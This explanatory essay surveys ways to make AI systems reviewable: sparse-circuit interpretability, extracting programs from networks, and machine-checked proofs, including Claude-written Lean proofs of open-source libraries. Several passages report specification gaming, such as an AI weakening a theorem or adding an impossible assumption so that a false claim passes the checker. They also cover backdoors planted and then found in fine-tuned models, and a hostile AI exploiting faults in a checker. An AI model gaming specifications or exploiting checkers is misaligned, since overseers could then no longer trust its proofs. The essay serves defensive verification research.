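In Python, a piece of text must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. After `print("hello world`, the next token should be `")`. If the text opened with a single quote, the next token should be `')`.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. The detector neuron is positive for either kind of quote, while the type neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. In a later layer, one attention head (a unit that copies information between tokens) uses the detector neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the type neuron's value from it.

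The head gives each token a score, here the detector's value, and raises e to that score. It then divides each result by the total to get the token's share of attention. With made-up values, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Detector | e^detector | Share of attention | Type | Share × type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 1 | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |
| `("` | 5 | 148.4 | 98.0% | 1 | 0.98 |
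| `hello` | 0 | 1 | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |
| `world` | 0 | 1 | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.98, and because it is positive, the network predicts a double quote. If the text had opened with a single quote, the type would be −1 and the total would be −0.98, so the network would predict a single quote.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw on one page. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand in this way, taking about a day for each.

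### A fault predicted from the circuit

In the second circuit, the network predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. Among 20 tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.1 and one gives 0.05, so a threshold of 0.07 separates them. Among 100 tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.02, so with the same threshold the network would wrongly predict one.

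Gao and colleagues tested the whole, unpruned network on long nested lists, and it made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the sparse network close a simple list with two brackets by putting extra open brackets in a comment before the list.

The paper's best evidence for reviewability is that the researchers read part of a trained network, predicted a fault on inputs outside the task they had studied, and found it. Code reviewers do the same when they notice a hidden counter that no test has triggered.

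### Circuits that the network does not use

Pruning changes the network, so the remaining circuit may not work the way the original network did. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on smaller models, which had two layers and 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. The main result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and two of the three sparse models did on the third. But Drori also found four signs that the circuits could misrepresent the network.

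First, pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. Drori pruned the network to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". About 30 nodes were enough to get more than 95% right, compared with about 10 for choosing the correct pronoun. Nothing in training would have rewarded this rule, so the pruning program must have assembled the circuit from parts with other uses. There are about 4 × 10^87 ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, which gives the program many combinations to try.

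Second, some circuits left out an important step. To choose a pronoun, the original network attended to the person's name. The pruned version spread its attention evenly over all the words, and it worked only because its remaining nodes responded to little except names.

Third, pruning changed what some nodes responded to. One node responded to female names in the pruned network but to male names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

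Fourth, the circuits could fail where the network succeeded. Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. In every sentence used for pruning, the two people were of opposite genders, so a circuit could also get the pronoun right by choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. Drori pruned one model 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits used this wrong rule and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The original network gave the right pronoun in 81% of such cases.

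Part of the problem may come from a step that rescales the numbers inside a transformer. After pruning, this step can amplify a few weak signals until they have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. They also became more faithful in one model but less faithful in another.

Drori criticizes the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is useful. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. One commenter on the post had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. Another suggested a harder test, in which an opponent tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which nodes outside it to switch off. A circuit that does the task alone should still work whichever of those nodes are switched off.

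Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits are not fully faithful by a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under that standard, an irrelevant node must be replaceable with any value it normally takes, not just its average. Drori's results show that a reviewer should not accept a circuit merely because it is small and gets the right answers. They don't undermine the bracket example, because its prediction came true in the unpruned network.

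In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to make high-stakes decisions with models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules, because a separate explanation of an opaque model may misrepresent it. A sparse transformer seems to avoid this problem, since its weights are the model. But the problem returns if the network is pruned for review, because the reviewer then studies a different network from the one that will run.

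### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without pruning. They set a single weight to zero, run the network on ordinary text from its field, and record where its predictions change. They then use a language model to generate up to 100 short Python conditions that might describe those places, such as "the current word is `import` or `from`".

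The researchers score each condition by rerunning the network. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the condition holds leaves the loss 0.0001 above normal, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only where the condition does not hold leaves the loss 0.0008 above normal, that recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. To pass, a condition must score at least 0.75 and hold at no more than half of all positions, since a condition that is always true would explain nothing.

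They then tested the best condition for each weight on ten new samples of text. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose descriptions were reliable on those samples.

| Network | Weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | about 1% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | about 2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | all | 1.5% |
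| Pythia-70m, a small dense language model | all | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%, than the table, which shows rates from the paper's strictest test. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed.

This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe. A reviewer does not have to trust the language model that wrote the descriptions, because the score comes from running the network. But some language models find more descriptions than others, and the choice of model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points under a less strict test.

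A weight's score also depends on what the conditions used to describe it can mention. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when conditions could mention only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When conditions could also look back eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Some of the unexplained weights may therefore have a simple purpose that the allowed conditions cannot express.

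Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable description. For the rest, the description shows where a weight matters but not what it computes there. Removing one weight at a time can also miss a weight's importance if other weights can do the same job. Gao and colleagues found such redundancy in their bracket circuit, where two layers did nearly the same calculation.

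### What the circuits leave unexplained

A circuit can help to show that a network does a task, but it can't show that the network does "nothing else", which the nuclear manual requires. The four main parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of them, and the other 32 may affect behaviour on other text. One node in the circuit appears to track quotation marks everywhere in the training data, but Gao and colleagues found that other nodes have additional uses.

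The simplified account of the bracket circuit is even less complete. It covers six main parts with 283 connections and leaves out neurons and attention channels with another 1,217. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of these models remain uninterpreted. A backdoor could sit in those parts, and the 20 tasks would reveal it only if one of them happened to contain the trigger.

The same researchers trained the models, wrote the tasks and interpreted the circuits. The Air Force would not accept this for nuclear critical software. The researchers published their code, weights and pruned circuits, and Drori's replication shows why outside checks are useful, but reviewers have no agreed method. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines how conclusions, such as whether two networks share a circuit, can change with the extraction method even when the networks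 and task stay the same.

### The cost of a readable network

When Gao and colleagues make a network sparser without making it larger, its circuits shrink but it predicts text less well. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts text better, because those weights can be placed among more possible connections. But larger networks take more computing to train, and the sparse models already need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability. Gao calls this "a terrible cost" in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

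Most of the multiplications in a sparse network are by zero, but graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers and cannot easily skip the zeros. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for dense blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues think sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones.

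A sparse network also needs the extra computation every time it runs. The seL4 proof took a lot of work, but it barely slowed the finished kernel.

These models are also far smaller than the ones people use. Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available language model, has about 1,800 times as many weights as the largest model in Gao and colleagues' main comparison has nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) lists this problem as unsolved. Newer experiments are also small. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes 35 five-layer models trained on short children's stories, 28 of which limit how many neurons can be active at once instead of how many weights are nonzero.

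The extra compute that sparse training needs would matter much less for a network as small as those in ACAS Xu, though Gao and colleagues did not try one. Verifiers can already prove properties of these networks, so sparse training would be most useful there for finding behaviour that nobody had thought to write a property about.

### Linking a sparse network to an existing one

Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build the most capable models this way, but they hope to use sparse networks to understand dense ones. To test the idea, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense model. Between each pair of layers, they added a "bridge" that translates the numbers inside one model into those of the other. They trained the pair to give the same answer as the dense model alone when a calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

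The researchers then gave both models a string that opened with a double quote, and changed the sparse model's node for the quote type to "single". When they translated this change through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model end a line with a colon, and the effect was weaker.

The tests suggest that the dense model stores information similar to the sparse model's, but they do not show that the dense model uses this information only in the way the sparse model does. A reviewer could therefore consult the sparse model but not rely on it alone. The same applies to the diagrams from which tools generate control software.

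In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace each weight matrix of a trained network with the product of two matrices that contain many zeros. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, which left 26.8 million nonzero weights, about a third of the original number. After they trained those weights further, the model predicted text about as well as a sparse model they had trained from scratch, and needed less than 1% as much data. They also replaced a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B.

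Their sparse model trained from scratch failed the necessity test on two of four tasks. This is weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' approach, because only 68% of its weights were zero, compared with up to 99.9% in the OpenAI models. A developer could replace the original network with the decomposed one, so that reviewers would at least study the network that runs. But a third of the weights would still be nonzero, which is far too many to read.

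Other methods restrict only part of an existing model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes attention sparse without reducing how well the model predicts text. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) retrains a model to concentrate one behaviour in a smaller circuit. On a final test, 91 of its 96 circuits stayed within the allowed loss of accuracy.

*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) restricts the small set of weights that developers add when they fine-tune a model. The researchers used these added weights to plant backdoors in three models with up to 7 billion weights. When they switched off the circuit they had found for each backdoor, the backdoor stopped working on at least 99.9% of new prompts. This addresses the threat of sabotage more directly than the task of closing strings does. But the researchers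 had planted the backdoors themselves, so the result does not show that a reviewer could find one without knowing it was there.

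## Replacing the network with code that can be checked

A circuit pruned from a network may misrepresent the network that will run. Developers can avoid this problem by extracting a program from the network and installing only the program. Reviewers then check the program against its specification, so it does not have to work the way the network did. Alternatively, an AI system can write ordinary code together with a formal proof about it, and developers can install the code without the AI system.

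### Decision trees from a trained network

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes an early extraction method called VIPER. The method starts with a network trained to play a game and fits a decision tree to its choices. A tree fitted only to the network's own games would do badly after its first mistake, because it would reach positions that the network never visits. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in each position, and fits a new tree to the old and new examples together.

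VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong choice lowers the score more. In the earlier collision-avoidance example, a turn scored −2 and flying straight scored −10, a gap of 8. With a distant intruder, flying straight might score 0 and a turn −1, a gap of 1. The first state would count eight times as much, so the tree's limited number of questions would go mainly to states where mistakes are most serious.

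Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree that provably never loses a toy version of the video game Pong, and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Both trees performed as well as the original networks. Each path through a tree is a list of simple comparisons, such as "the ball is left of the paddle", which a solver can handle far more easily than hundreds of ReLUs. But the Pong tree received the ball's position as numbers, so it did not have to find the ball in a picture.

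### From a recurrent network to Python

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a few numbers, called its hidden state, as a memory of what it has read. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that turns such networks into Python programs.

Suppose a network has learned to tell whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Its hidden state might be close to 0.3 after an even number and close to 1.9 after an odd number. MIPS replaces these values with whole numbers, here 0 and 1, and records how the state changes:

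| State | Next bit | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

It then searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. Here the new state is 1 when exactly one of the other two values is 1, which Python writes as `^`:

```python
def odd(bits):
    s = 0
    for x in bits:
        s = s ^ x
    return s
```

A reviewer can prove this program correct for sequences of any length. The state is correct before the program reads the first bit, since zero is even, and each pass keeps it correct. Testers could never prove the same of the network by running it on examples.

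Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS and the language model GPT-4 on 62 tasks. MIPS solved 32, including 13 that GPT-4 did not, and GPT-4 solved 30, including 11 that MIPS did not. Neither solved the remaining 19. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. The more lasting advantage of MIPS is that it does not learn from human-written code, so it does not depend on anyone having programmed the algorithm before.

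*Weights to Code* (2026) applies the idea to a variant of the transformer called the Discrete Transformer, extracting human-readable programs from it. Like MIPS, this method extracts algorithms, and it can succeed only if the network has learned something that a short program can express.

### When understanding shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues kept the network but used an understanding of its weights to prove how accurate it is. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. With ten numbers, there would be about 10^18 possible inputs.

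Suppose a researcher can prove from the weights that, for any given largest number, the network's hardest case is one copy of that number and three copies of the number just below it. The researcher then needs to run only those 63 hard cases, plus the one where all four numbers are zero, to cover all 16.8 million possible inputs.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave a tighter bound on accuracy. A proof is therefore a useful test of an explanation, because an explanation that misdescribes the network will lead to a poor bound or none.

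The main obstacle was noise, the small differences between a weight matrix and any simple description of it. A proof must cover the case where all these differences favour the wrong answer. If the right answer leads by 0.3 and four differences could each reduce that lead by up to 0.1, the proof fails, even if in practice they nearly cancel. Larger networks have many more such differences to add up.

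### Why it matters less who wrote the code

Here is the consent routine again, in the proof language Lean, with its specification and a proof:

```lean
def permit (a b f : Bool) : Bool :=
  a && b && !f

theorem permit_spec (a b f : Bool) :
    permit a b f = true ↔ (a = true ∧ b = true ∧ f = false) := by
  cases a <;> cases b <;> cases f <;> decide
```

The theorem states that the routine permits the command exactly when both consents are set and the fault flag is not. The proof, on the last line, splits each input into its two possible values and checks the eight resulting cases by calculation. If the author had typed "or" instead of "and", Lean would have rejected the proof.

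A reviewer has to read the theorem but can skip the proof, however long it is and whoever wrote it, because a program checks it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an excellent job for language models. A model may produce nonsense, but the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker, rather than the AI system, becomes part of the trusted computing base, and it is small enough for people to examine closely.

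Mathematicians already accept proofs on this basis. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted Claude's 17.4-million-line Lean proof of the most famous open problem about prime numbers. When Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that its theorem matched the statement in Lean's mathematics library. Both checks are necessary because an author could otherwise add the conclusion as an axiom or prove an easier theorem.

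### The proofs for 123 libraries

Claude has also written proofs about software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that covered 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test requires that the program never crash, and the team turned this requirement into a theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 such tests that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no memory error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. Rocq, another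 proof language, checked the results.

The work took a few weeks, whereas the seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. But most of the new proofs show only that a program does not crash, which is much less than the seL4 team proved.

The proofs are too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts them at about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a figure of a billion.

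A proof attempt fails if the program can crash, so Claude had to fix some libraries first. OpenNET reports hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. For the libraries Claude fixed, the guarantee covers the repaired version, not the one people had installed. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications of those that Claude failed to prove.

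The project also included two stronger results. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, meets the format's published specification. It also wrote a new interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter follows Python's rules. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences all came from edge cases the team already knew about. This comparison can expose mistakes in the written rules, which the proof assumes are correct.

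### What people still have to review

"Never crashes" is a short specification that few people would dispute, but it is weak. A decompression program would satisfy it even if it produced no output, or if it deleted the user's files and then exited normally. A reviewer of nuclear weapon software has to show that a program does its job "and nothing else", which would require a much stronger theorem.

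A specification can be weak in ways that are easy to miss. Replacing the double arrow `↔` in the consent routine's theorem with a single arrow `→` would make the theorem require only that every permitted command has both consents and no fault. A routine that always refused would then pass. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted has a reason to make this kind of change.

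Cornish and colleagues asked an AI system to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since the powers are 1, 3, 9 and so on. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a theorem that Lean would accept.

This problem is fairly common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% meant what they should. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. Using a second language model as the reviewer helps only partly. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, such reviewers missed a quarter of the bad specifications.

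The proof may also describe the wrong program. If a language model rewrites code in a proof language and proves a theorem about its own version, that version may leave out something important. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to model the part of the Etcd database that keeps copies of data in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such descriptions by leading language models scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program.

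Proving theorems about the object code avoids this, because the proof concerns the file that will run. It also removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. Anthropic and Theorem worked this way on code for RISC-V processors. The x86 processors found in most PCs have instructions that are harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V's. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86.

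Someone still has to write that description of the processor and operating system, and reviewers have to trust it. The Anthropic project assumed that programs run a single sequence of instructions and load no outside code while running. OpenNET notes that faults could still occur from parallel tasks, code loaded later or malfunctioning hardware.

Such gaps cause real failures. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a proved version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, which the proof did not cover. Nine years earlier, when people still wrote the proofs, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, most of them also in supporting code that the proofs did not cover.

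The checker needs review too, especially if the author is hostile or is an AI system that will exploit any fault it finds. Using several independently written checkers makes exploiting a fault much harder, since a false proof would have to pass all of them.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from programs to everything an AI system does in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts:

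- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may give a probability instead of a certainty.

The monitor that stops an aircraft from hitting the ground is a small example. Its world model is that the aircraft descends at speed *v* and can slow its descent at rate *a*. Its specification is that the height never reaches zero. The proof is a calculation showing that a recovery needs *v*²/(2*a*) of height.

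Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency adopted the idea for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple. The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would check another AI's proposed actions against a world model before allowing them.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is always about a model, not the physical world. Engineers can model an aircraft's descent well, but nobody has a model of the human body good enough to prove that a newly designed molecule is harmless. Even with such a model, nobody could measure a particular person's starting state in enough detail.

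Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose engineers know only that the aircraft slows its descent by between 30 and 45 metres per second every second. They can use the lower figure, so a descent at 100 metres per second needs 100²/60, or about 167 metres, to stop, instead of the 125 in the earlier example. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup if the two diverge.

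The reply works when the uncertainty is small enough to leave useful actions available. In the aircraft example, allowing for the uncertainty means giving up 42 metres of height. For the molecule, an accurate range of possible effects would run from harmless to lethal, and the verifier would have to reject nearly everything. Making proofs easier to produce does not solve this. Tolmach and Klaus find that even for ordinary software, the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the right model and specification.

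### Functions that still need a network

Developers used networks for collision avoidance and cruise altitude to save memory or computing time, although a table or an ordinary algorithm could do both jobs. An AI system that can write a more compact program and prove it correct might remove the reason for using a network.

Recognising a runway or a hostile aircraft in an image is different, because nobody has specified in terms of pixels what either looks like. An AI system could write ordinary code for the task and might prove that the code never crashes or misses a deadline, but without a specification it could not prove that the code recognises runways correctly. If the code contained thousands of numbers tuned to fit examples, reviewers would have the same difficulty with those numbers as with a network's weights.

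Designers can sometimes change the problem so that ordinary code can solve it. An instrument landing system has transmitters at the runway that send out two radio tones, and an aircraft to one side of the centre line receives one tone more strongly than the other. Ordinary code can compare the two signal strengths and steer accordingly, without having to recognise the runway. This method works only at runways that have the transmitters.
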